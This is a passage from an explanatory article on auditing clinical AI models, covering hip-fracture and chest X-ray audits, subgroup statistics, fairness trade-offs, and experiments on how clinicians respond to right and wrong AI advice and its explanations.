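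They also used software to cluster patients by the network's internal activations, and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% of the low-error cluster, so a reviewer would probably have spotted the difference. The clusters helped little on X-rays of bones and joints. The network was much better at detecting metal implants (AUROC 0.98) than degenerative joint disease (0.76), but the two clusters contained similar proportions of each. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests a general weakness of this approach. Training encourages networks to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as how a technician took the image, so their activations may not separate the images on which that variation causes errors.

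### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for this kind of search, adapted from a general framework for auditing AI. It defines an algorithmic error as any inaccurate output, and also counts a correct output that clearly came from a flawed process, because the same flaw will probably cause wrong outputs later. A failure mode is a tendency to go wrong under particular conditions, such as when a patient has an unusual bone disease.

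The audit has five steps:

1. Scoping: the auditors write down what the model is for, who should use it and on which patients, and what benefit they expect. They also name any outcome so bad that it must never happen.
2. Mapping: they trace the path from the patient's data to the treatment decision and list what could go wrong along the way. They rate each risk by its severity, how often it is likely to occur and how easily staff would detect it.
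3. Artifact collection: they gather test data, a description of the training data, earlier evaluations and, if possible, access to the model.
4. Testing: they read the errors, measure subgroups and try inputs that they expect to cause trouble.
5. Reflection: they decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the model, and plan the next audit.

The ratings in the second step combine into a "risk priority number". In an audit of a hip-fracture model, severity ran from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The auditors dropped the rating for detection because staff would have struggled to notice most of the failures during their ordinary work. Liu and colleagues stress that the number only ranks risks and that no cutoff makes a model safe. They also acknowledge that this kind of risk analysis has problems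 with reproducibility.

Hospitals can do most of a failure and subgroup review even when the model is opaque. According to Liu and colleagues, running new cases through a model and recording its outputs gives most of the benefit of having its code. The training images are also a low priority, since a network can make almost no errors on them and still fail on new patients. But auditors need a description of who was in the training data, because failures are likely in groups with few patients.

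A developer can respond to an audit by retraining the model or changing its threshold. A hospital usually can't retrain the model, but it can add a human check, exclude certain patients or stop using the model. It can also set a minimum level of performance in advance and switch the model off if results fall below that level. Excluding a group protects those patients from the model's errors, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may create a two-tier service if the alternative is slower or worse.

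### Errors that a radiologist would not make

The hip-fracture audit shows how much a thorough review can add to excellent test results. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) tested a model trained on 45,786 hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. On 200 hips with a fracture and 200 without, the model's AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. Its sensitivity of 95.5% and specificity of 99.5% were higher than those of any doctor in the study.

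The comparison was slightly unfair to the radiologists because the team counted an answer as a miss if it said a fracture was likely but further imaging was needed. In a second analysis that counted such answers as fractures, the radiologists' AUROC rose to about 0.985.

The team then ran the model on 81 hips from Stanford, 40 of them with fractures. Judged by AUROC alone, which was still 0.980, the model would have seemed to work about as well at Stanford as in Adelaide. But at the threshold from Adelaide it missed 10 of the 40 fractures, a sensitivity of 75%, which the team calls clinically unusable. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised the sensitivity to 97% and reduced the specificity from 100% to 88%. The team chose the new threshold using the same 81 X-rays, so it would need testing on other patients. A threshold can also produce too many false positives at a new site.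 *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports that sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external tests but that specificity fell by up to 24%.

In the Adelaide study, the model made 10 errors on the 400 hips, and a radiologist reviewed all 10. Several involved abnormal bones. The auditors then searched the whole set and found six hips with Paget's disease, which distorts bone, or a severely deformed joint. The model was wrong about three of the six, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall. If the auditors had chosen this group in advance, the probability of finding three or more of the 10 errors in it by chance would have been less than 1 in 4,000. But they chose it after seeing the errors, and might have noticed any of dozens of other patterns, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

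The most surprising error was a missed fracture in which the broken bone had moved well out of place. People find such fractures easy to see. The subgroup figures did not reveal the problem, because the model's AUROC was 1.000 after rounding for both moderately and severely displaced fractures, higher than the radiologists'. A single fracture can still fall below the threshold when the AUROC is that high. Someone had to open the image to find out what kind of fracture the model had missed.

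Heat maps suggested a possible cause. The model seemed to focus on the smooth curve along the inner side of a healthy hip, and in this patient the broken pieces happened to form a similar curve. Little can be concluded from one case, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say, but a hospital could test the idea by collecting more cases of displaced fractures.

### How much a clean record proves

Reviewers may also find no failures, and it is easy to read too much into that. If a model fails in a share *p* of cases, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

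highest plausible failure rate = 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, a model with no failures in 100 cases could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, since the chance of seeing no failures at that rate is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The hip model raised no false alarms on Stanford's 41 healthy hips, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 7%.

The rule also gives the number of cases a review needs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that affects 1% of cases, reviewers must look at about 300 cases. To have the same chance of seeing a failure that affects 1% of hips with abnormal bones, they need about 300 such hips. At the rate in the Adelaide set (6 in 400), they would have to search about 20,000 hips to find that many. The cases must also be a fair sample of those the model will be used on, so demonstrations chosen by a vendor do not qualify.

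An apparent failure by a language model may also come from the answer format or the scoring software, as it often did in the studies by Fraile Navarro and colleagues and by Basu and colleagues. Before deciding what went wrong, reviewers should save the exact text that caused an error and run it several times with small changes in wording.

### Measuring a group with few patients

An error review ends with a suspicion about a group, and confirming it takes a lot of patients. Suppose a model detects 16 of 20 ill patients in some group, and its overall sensitivity is 90%. The group's sensitivity is 80%, which looks worse, but with so few patients it could easily be chance. A common formula for the 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

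( *s* + z²/2*n* ± z √( *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + z²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/*n* )

where *s* is the observed sensitivity, *n* is the number of ill patients and z is 1.96.

| Ill patients detected | Sensitivity | 95% interval | Compatible with 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% | Yes |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% | No |

Only the larger sample shows that the model performs worse in this group. The smaller sample doesn't show equal performance either, because its results are also consistent with a sensitivity of 60%. A finding of "no significant difference between groups" is therefore weak reassurance unless the report also gives the confidence interval.

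How precisely a hospital can measure sensitivity in a group depends on the number of *ill* patients in that group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 90% and 80% in two groups, a hospital needs about 200 ill patients in each. If 3% of its patients have sepsis and 10% belong to a particular group, it needs almost 67,000 patients to find 200 with sepsis in that group.

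Testing many groups can produce false findings. If a hospital tests 20 groups in which the model works equally well, with a 5% risk of a false finding in each independent test, the chance of at least one false finding is about 64%. Liu and colleagues therefore use subgroup results to identify possible high-risk groups, which auditors should then confirm in a large enough sample. In the meantime, a hospital can reasonably add a human check for a group with poor results in a small sample, if the check costs little and a missed case would be serious.

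### Patients whom chest X-ray models call healthy

Public collections of X-rays are large enough for many of these comparisons. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 707,626 X-rays from Boston, Stanford and the NIH, separately and combined. They measured underdiagnosis as the share of ill patients whom a model wrongly labelled "no finding", meaning no disease. If a hospital used such a model to decide which X-rays doctors should read first, those patients would go to the back of the queue.

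In the Boston data, the rate of missed disease was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. For example, Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women. The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false reports of disease in healthy people. This is evidence against the explanation that these patients' X-rays were simply harder to classify, which should have increased both kinds of error.

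In the NIH data, underdiagnosis rates were instead highest among men and patients over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that the rate for patients over 80 came from only 37 X-rays. The NIH hospital also admits only patients with illnesses that its researchers are studying.

All these rates depend on labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports. If radiologists overlook disease more often in some groups, the labels will miss it too. A network that also overlooks the disease then counts as correct, and one that detects it counts as wrong, so the true differences between groups could be larger or smaller than the measured ones.

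The ranking of the groups also depends on the measure. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues calculated a second rate, the share of patients labelled "no finding" who were ill. By this measure the networks did better for women than for men, and for younger patients than for older ones. They explain that fewer of the young patients were ill in the first place.

### Why equal error rates and equal calibration conflict

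The same conflict can arise with a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a model estimates every patient's risk as either 50% or 5%, and both figures are exactly right in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. The hospital flags every patient whose estimated risk is 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a risk of 50% | 400 (200 ill) | 100 (50 ill) |
| Patients with a risk of 5% | 600 (30 ill) | 900 (45 ill) |
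| Share of the group that is ill | 23% | 9.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% |
| Ill patients flagged | 87% | 53% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 26% | 6% |

Flagged patients are equally likely to be ill in both groups, but an ill patient in Group B is much more likely than one in Group A not to be flagged. The hospital could raise the sensitivity in Group B to 87% by also flagging about 650 randomly chosen patients from those with a risk of 5%. But then only 11% of the flagged patients in Group B would be ill, and staff would have good reason to take those flags less seriously.

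This is not a peculiarity of the example. From the definitions of the measures,

share of healthy patients flagged = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

where *p* is the share of the group that is ill and PPV is the positive predictive value. If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but a different *p*, the share of healthy patients flagged has to differ, unless the model never raises a false alarm. A hospital can't make all of these equal by finding a cleverer algorithm.

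Like the underdiagnosed groups in Boston, Group B has more missed disease and fewer false alarms. Part of the gap between younger and older patients could therefore come from the difference in how common disease is. A missed diagnosis is just as bad for a young patient whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. Adding more young patients to the training data would help only as far as it made the model better at telling ill patients from healthy ones.

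How a hospital uses the model determines which measure matters more when comparing patient groups. If "no finding" sends a patient to the back of a queue, missed disease is the main harm, and the hospital should compare sensitivity. If doctors read the score as a risk and weigh it against the dangers of a treatment, it should be calibrated in every group, because a score that is consistently too low for one group will lead to undertreatment of that group. Calibration can be roughly checked even in small groups. If the predicted risks in a group add up to 30 expected cases and 45 occur, the observed-to-expected ratio is 1.5, with a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 2.0, so the model is probably underestimating risk.

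A hospital could also use a different threshold for each group, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see several problems with this. Estimates of the right threshold are unreliable in small groups, and each added characteristic multiplies the number of thresholds. People also don't always report their race the same way. Sometimes the only way to make both error rates equal across groups is to deliberately make the model worse for one group, which seems unlikely to help anyone.

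### Cost as a stand-in for need

A model can pass all of these checks and still be unfair if it predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the program automatically selected patients for enrolment if they scored at or above the 97th percentile. For patients from the 55th to the 96th percentile, the decision was partly up to their doctor.

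Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score from the program. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had 26% more chronic illnesses on average. The program predicted how much a patient's care would cost, which its users took as a measure of how ill the patient was. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of patients receiving extra help who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

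A health system that compared the scores with actual costs could have found them accurate for both groups, because the fault was in choosing cost as the outcome to predict. To find that fault, it had to compare the scores with a measure closer to need, such as the number of chronic illnesses or signs of uncontrolled disease. Hospitals can likewise ask whether the billing codes or antibiotic orders used to train a sepsis model accurately identify the patients who had sepsis.

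### Race in the image, and fixes that fail elsewhere

A model can still learn race when race is left out of its inputs. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race and got AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays. They tested several simple explanations, but these predicted race much less accurately. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses at most 0.61, and breast density combined with age 0.61. The networks still did better than chance on heavily blurred images, and they usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole image.

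AI models can predict a patient's race from medical images, which radiologists can't do, but this may not hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that predictions of race from ultrasound videos of the heart were less accurate and did not carry over well between institutions. The networks seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. In *Bias in vital signs*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

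A network that can predict race may not use it in a diagnosis. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on the Boston data with different methods and settings. Models whose activations contained more information about age, race or sex tended to differ more between those groups in how often they missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for age and the "no finding" label. This supports the idea that the models use demographic shortcuts but doesn't prove it, since age also has real links to disease.

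Training methods that discourage such shortcuts worked well on patients from the same hospital. In models trained without these methods to detect an enlarged heart, the rate of missed cases differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some models trained with the methods closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. But when predicting "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates between the two groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration, as expected mathematically.

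Improvements in fairness often did not carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but in 5 of the 16 combinations the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere.

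The 2023 preprint of *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* compares one model's errors at Stanford and in Boston. At Stanford, the model wrongly labelled ill men and ill women healthy at nearly the same rate. In Boston, the rate was 0.8 percentage points higher for men and 3.9 higher for women, which left a gap of 3.2 points. No check at Stanford could have revealed this gap, because it did not exist there. A developer's assurance that a model was fair when tested therefore does not guarantee that it will be fair at another hospital.

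When the team selected models using only Boston data, choosing those that contained the least demographic information led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing those with the smallest gap in Boston. This approach is useful for developers, but it is less suitable where a characteristic affects the disease, as sex does in breast cancer.

### Newer models and groups that nobody recorded

More recent models learn from X-rays and the radiologists' reports on them, without a list of diagnoses for each image. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares one such model, CheXzero, with three radiologists on 666 X-rays from Stanford. On the three findings the paper highlights, CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but its rate of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did.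 In the Boston data, it wrongly called women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 healthy more often than others, much as the 2021 networks had. Training on reports could in theory reduce the bias that models pick up from human labels, but radiologists also write the reports, so it is not surprising that the pattern persisted.

On X-rays from Spain, the gap between men and women was more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults was more than 20 points for 45 of them. The individual figures need caution because some are based on few X-rays. The largest gap between the sexes, 24.1 points for multiple nodules, had a published interval of 22.5 to 26.0, which is far too narrow for 102 X-rays. If those X-rays were split evenly between men and women, the gap would be uncertain by about 12 points in each direction, even if the model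 had caught every case in one sex. A 100-point gap between age groups for breathing tubes in the neck came from 163 X-rays of patients of all ages, so the youngest and oldest groups may have contained very few.

The direct comparison with radiologists is an important advance over the earlier work because it separates a model's bias from the difficulty of the cases. A gap that radiologists share may mean that the disease is harder to see in some patients. In the hip-fracture audit, for example, both the model and the radiologists did slightly worse on patients over 80 than on the whole set.

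Researchers are also looking for failures in groups that aren't recorded in any database. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups on which models fail often don't match the patient information developers have. Most methods for improving a model's worst results assume that someone has already defined the groups, or can at least approximate them.

A hospital therefore needs more than the usual list of age, sex and race. Liu and colleagues recommend three sources of groups:

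- the characteristics that studies routinely report, including other illnesses and the place of treatment
- groups that experts consider risky for this particular task, such as untreated patients, subtle forms of the disease, images from one type of scanner or, in dermatology, patients with darker skin
- groups that come to light when someone reads the errors

Checking every combination of patient characteristics is impractical. Two sexes, five age bands, five racial groups and three kinds of insurance make 150 groups, many with hardly any ill patients. It makes more sense to choose a few groups in which a missed case would do the most harm, write them down before looking at the results, and focus the labelling on them.

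### Questions for a vendor or committee

A clinician who has a say in whether her hospital uses a model could ask:

- Who read the errors, and can she see them? Ten missed fractures mean one thing if they are all subtle and another if one is obvious.
- Which form of the disease is most dangerous, and what is the model's sensitivity for it before treatment begins?
- How many ill patients were in each group, and what are the 95% intervals? A vendor who gives only percentages may have tested 20 people.
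- Did the developers train the model to predict need itself or a stand-in such as cost, and for which patients is the stand-in misleading?
- Is the model calibrated in each group, and how do its error rates differ? If the developers made one of these equal, what happened to the others?
- Do the subgroup results and the threshold come from this hospital's own patients? If not, when will the hospital test them?
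- Do doctors have the same gaps between groups when they read these cases without the model?
- Which patients should staff keep away from the model, how will staff recognise them, and who will see those patients instead?

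## Experiments on clinicians who check AI advice

When a hospital learns that a model does badly on some group of patients, the easiest remedy is to have a clinician check the output. This works only if the clinician notices errors and knows what to do instead. Developers add explanations, such as heat maps and written reasons, partly to help clinicians notice errors, but tests on the model alone can't show whether they do. Researchers therefore give clinicians cases with known diagnoses, include some wrong AI advice, and compare how well the clinicians do with and without an explanation.

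### Biased predictions about breathless patients

In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, Bihorac (2026) describes a large experiment of this kind that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read about patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, blood tests and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

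The clinicians assessed two cases without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They assessed six more with a model's predictions, which were systematically biased in three of the six. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw which areas of the X-ray the model had used.

| | Change from the 73.0% baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
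| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

So the clinicians did not reliably catch the wrong advice. This is automation bias, since they had the patient's history, test results and X-ray and had done better without the model. Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss before rounding, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations may have slightly increased the loss or recovered almost two thirds of it, but they almost certainly didn't recover all of it.

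These figures also give a rough idea of how much bad advice it takes to cancel the benefit of good advice. If a share *q* of patients get biased predictions, the average change in accuracy without explanations is

2.9 × (1 − *q*) − 11.3 × *q*

which is zero when *q* is about 20%. With explanations, the same calculation gives about 33%, though both figures are uncertain. Below that share, a hospital would see its average accuracy rise while clinicians did worse on the patients for whom the model was biased. In the experiment the share was half, far more than a hospital would tolerate, so these clinicians had more chances to become suspicious than they would on a ward.

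### Lay people looking at moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis of a skin photo. Some participants saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Others saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

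In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photos showed melanoma or a harmless mole, once with an AI's advice and once without. The researchers picked the photos so that the AI was right about 10 of them. Average accuracy was 69.7% without the AI and 75.8% with it, but the effect differed greatly depending on whether the advice was right.

| Shown with the prediction | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
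|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more a type of explanation helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. This would happen if the explanations made people follow the AI more without making them better at telling good advice from bad. The differences between neighbouring rows are small, but written explanations hurt significantly more than confidence alone when the AI was wrong.

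Written explanations still produced an overall gain of 7.7, calculated as (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people had relied on the AI to the same degree whatever its accuracy, the gain would have disappeared once the AI was right only 61% of the time. For confidence alone, the figure is 63%. An evaluation that reported only average accuracy would therefore favour written explanations for almost any AI worth using, and would not show that they made its errors more harmful.

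GPT-4V rarely invented signs that weren't in the photo. More often it applied a real criterion to an ambiguous feature. For one harmless but irregular mole that the AI had called melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but someone with no training has no way of knowing that harmless moles can be asymmetric too.

### Did the doctors resist, or had they nothing to lose?

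Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a much harder task. Each physician saw 12 photos drawn from 34 skin conditions and typed in up to three diagnoses per photo. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. The physicians' first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases without the AI, and its advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw.

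Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was wrong nearly nine times out of ten. Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. The lead author told Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and catches a bad explanation by checking the AI against that diagnosis.

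A floor effect could explain the result just as well. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 points. Wrong advice lowered the lay people's accuracy from 69.7% by between 14.6 and 21.1 points, so they lost roughly 21% to 30% of their correct answers. If the physicians had lost the same share, their accuracy would have fallen by only 2.4 to 3.5 points. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, for a total of about 380 decisions, or 95 for each type of explanation. A fall of 3.5 points is about three decisions in 95, far too few to distinguish from chance.

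Accuracy is also the wrong measure of whether physicians resist wrong advice. Suppose a patient has a rash from Lyme disease. The physician thinks it is eczema, then switches to psoriasis because the AI wrongly suggests it. Both diagnoses are wrong, so accuracy is unchanged, although the AI's bad advice changed the diagnosis. Researchers need to count how often physicians adopt the AI's wrong diagnosis.

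To allow for the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues also gave it to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This is some evidence that expertise is protective. They also found more "deferential" participants, defined as those who were never right when the AI was wrong, among the students. But this measure mixes trust with lack of knowledge. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of missing every case the AI got wrong, and so of being counted as deferential. For the same reason, the definition alone made it likely that deferential participants would be the least accurate without AI, as the study found.

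The study is more convincing on fairness. The developers had trained the AI to perform similarly on light and dark skin, and when lay people used it, the gap in their accuracy between light and dark skin fell from 3.2 points to 1.7. Xu and colleagues compare this with an earlier study by Groh and colleagues, in which an AI with 84% accuracy narrowed the gap in physicians' diagnoses and one with 47% accuracy widened it. Improving an AI's advice may therefore do more for equity than explaining the advice better.

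### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The most favourable result for explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave each of 101 US radiologists 20 cases from an image quiz in the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a plain diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought).

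| | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed the advice when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two rows depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues believe seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

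The paper's figures give little support for this. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when it included step-by-step reasoning as when it gave only a diagnosis. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its reasoning contained an error, they still accepted the diagnosis 94% of the time, so they don't seem to have judged the diagnosis by its reasoning.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also improved its advice, which was correct on 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. That extra correct case could account for as much as 5 of the 7.2 points that separated radiologists who saw the reasoning from those who saw a plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways, with different results. After they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists who saw the reasoning still had about 1.7 times the odds of being right.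 But in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference, with accuracy of 94% with reasoning, 90% with a plain diagnosis and 96% with the list. Spitzer and colleagues note that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the AI's advice made the most difference. A cleaner experiment would show every group the same diagnosis and vary only whether the reasoning came with it.

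GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases, and radiologists who saw its list of five diagnoses mostly stayed with that choice, even though the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of those cases. A list of alternatives may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it seems. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five feels complete, so readers stop looking for alternatives of their own.

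### Trust rises more reliably than accuracy

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built an AI that justifies its diagnosis with the visual signs dermatologists use. Compared with the same kind of advice without explanations, its advice increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

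The group then simplified the explanations to show only the sign the AI was most confident about. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain advice and 82.7% with explanations. This time the difference was significant, but each dermatologist judged only 16 lesions, so the average gain was less than half a lesion, and 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations. They judged the same lesions first with plain advice and then with explanations, so a second look may account for part of the gain.

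The team also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. With plain advice, their gaze settled on about 20 points when they disagreed with the AI and 14 when they agreed. Explanations raised both numbers slightly. But for the cases the AI got wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between plain and explained advice, so there is no sign that explanations made dermatologists look harder at the AI's errors.

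Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. About two thirds of the studies had 10 or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated 31 at high risk of bias. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they made things worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the negative studies, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that researchers had deliberately made wrong.

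The review also reports better decisions in 23 of 34 studies, but some of the improvement came from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation. In one of the more rigorous studies, 35 neurosurgeons correctly diagnosed 82.5% of brain scans on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a heat map added. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. A study that compared only the first and last figures would have appeared to show a six-point benefit from explainable AI.

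AI advice can make clinicians more confident without making them much more accurate. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested a system that recommends insulin doses and lists the factors behind each one. Junior clinicians chose doses more accurately with it, while senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed. Both groups became more confident.

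### When review lowers accuracy

If clinicians accept some wrong advice and reject some right advice, a patient might do better without their review. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla made this argument in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026). They claim that AI alone is likely to become better than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI, at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease.

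epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises their evidence. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, not all of them medical, found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. In one medical study, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 76% for physicians who were using it.

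Some simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right. Let *o* be the share of those in which the clinician overrules it and ends up wrong, and *r* the share of the AI's errors that she replaces with the right answer. Then

accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

and review helps only if

*r* > *a* × *o* / (1 − *a*)

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of the radiology cases correctly, and the radiologists rejected about 8% of its correct diagnoses. Their review would have improved on GPT-4's accuracy if they had corrected more than 0.8 × 0.08 / 0.2 = 32% of its errors. They rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses, but a rejection improves accuracy only if the radiologist then gives the right diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so the radiologists must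 have replaced fewer than a third of its wrong diagnoses with the right one.

The condition becomes harder to meet as models improve. If the AI were right 95% of the time and clinicians still rejected 8% of its right answers, they would lose 7.6 percentage points of accuracy and could gain at most 5 by correcting its errors. Experts may find it especially hard to stop rejecting good advice. According to epocrates, reluctance to follow algorithms appears in three quarters of studies and is strongest among people with the most expertise.

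Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, GPT-4V and GPT-4o). Newer models make fewer mistakes on such cases, so clinicians using them would see wrong advice less often than the participants did. That wouldn't make them any better at recognising it, and they may well check less carefully when nearly all the advice they check is right.

The arithmetic is sound, but the rates measured in these experiments may not apply on a ward. In a written case, the AI and the physician have the same facts, which removes much of what a clinician could add. Adam Hart refused to give his patient fluid because he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. With a written summary, either both he and the AI would have known about the catheter or neither would. The formula also counts every error equally, so a physician who wrongly overrules ten harmless recommendations but stops one fatal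 one lowers the accuracy, even though she has probably helped her patients.

Robert Wachter, whose book the JAMA essay criticises, agrees with some of the essay's argument. In a published exchange, *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), he accepts that AI will often beat doctors when someone has already selected the relevant facts, and that doctors may then get in the way. But patients often don't know which facts are relevant. Wachter cites an Oxford study in which AI made much worse diagnoses when lay people described a case to it than when it read the written case.

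Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the lay people in that study were relaying someone else's symptoms, and that one of them turned "the worst headache" of a patient's life into a bad headache. A real patient would not have made that mistake. They also point to a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients by online chat. Physicians who then saw the patients had access to the AI's treatment recommendations, yet recommended worse treatments on average than the AI did. This is better evidence than a written case, but busy physicians may not have read or considered the recommendations.

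Epocrates points out that nearly all the other evidence in the essay comes from written cases and simulations. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians. Two of its four authors have a commercial interest in AI that works without doctors.

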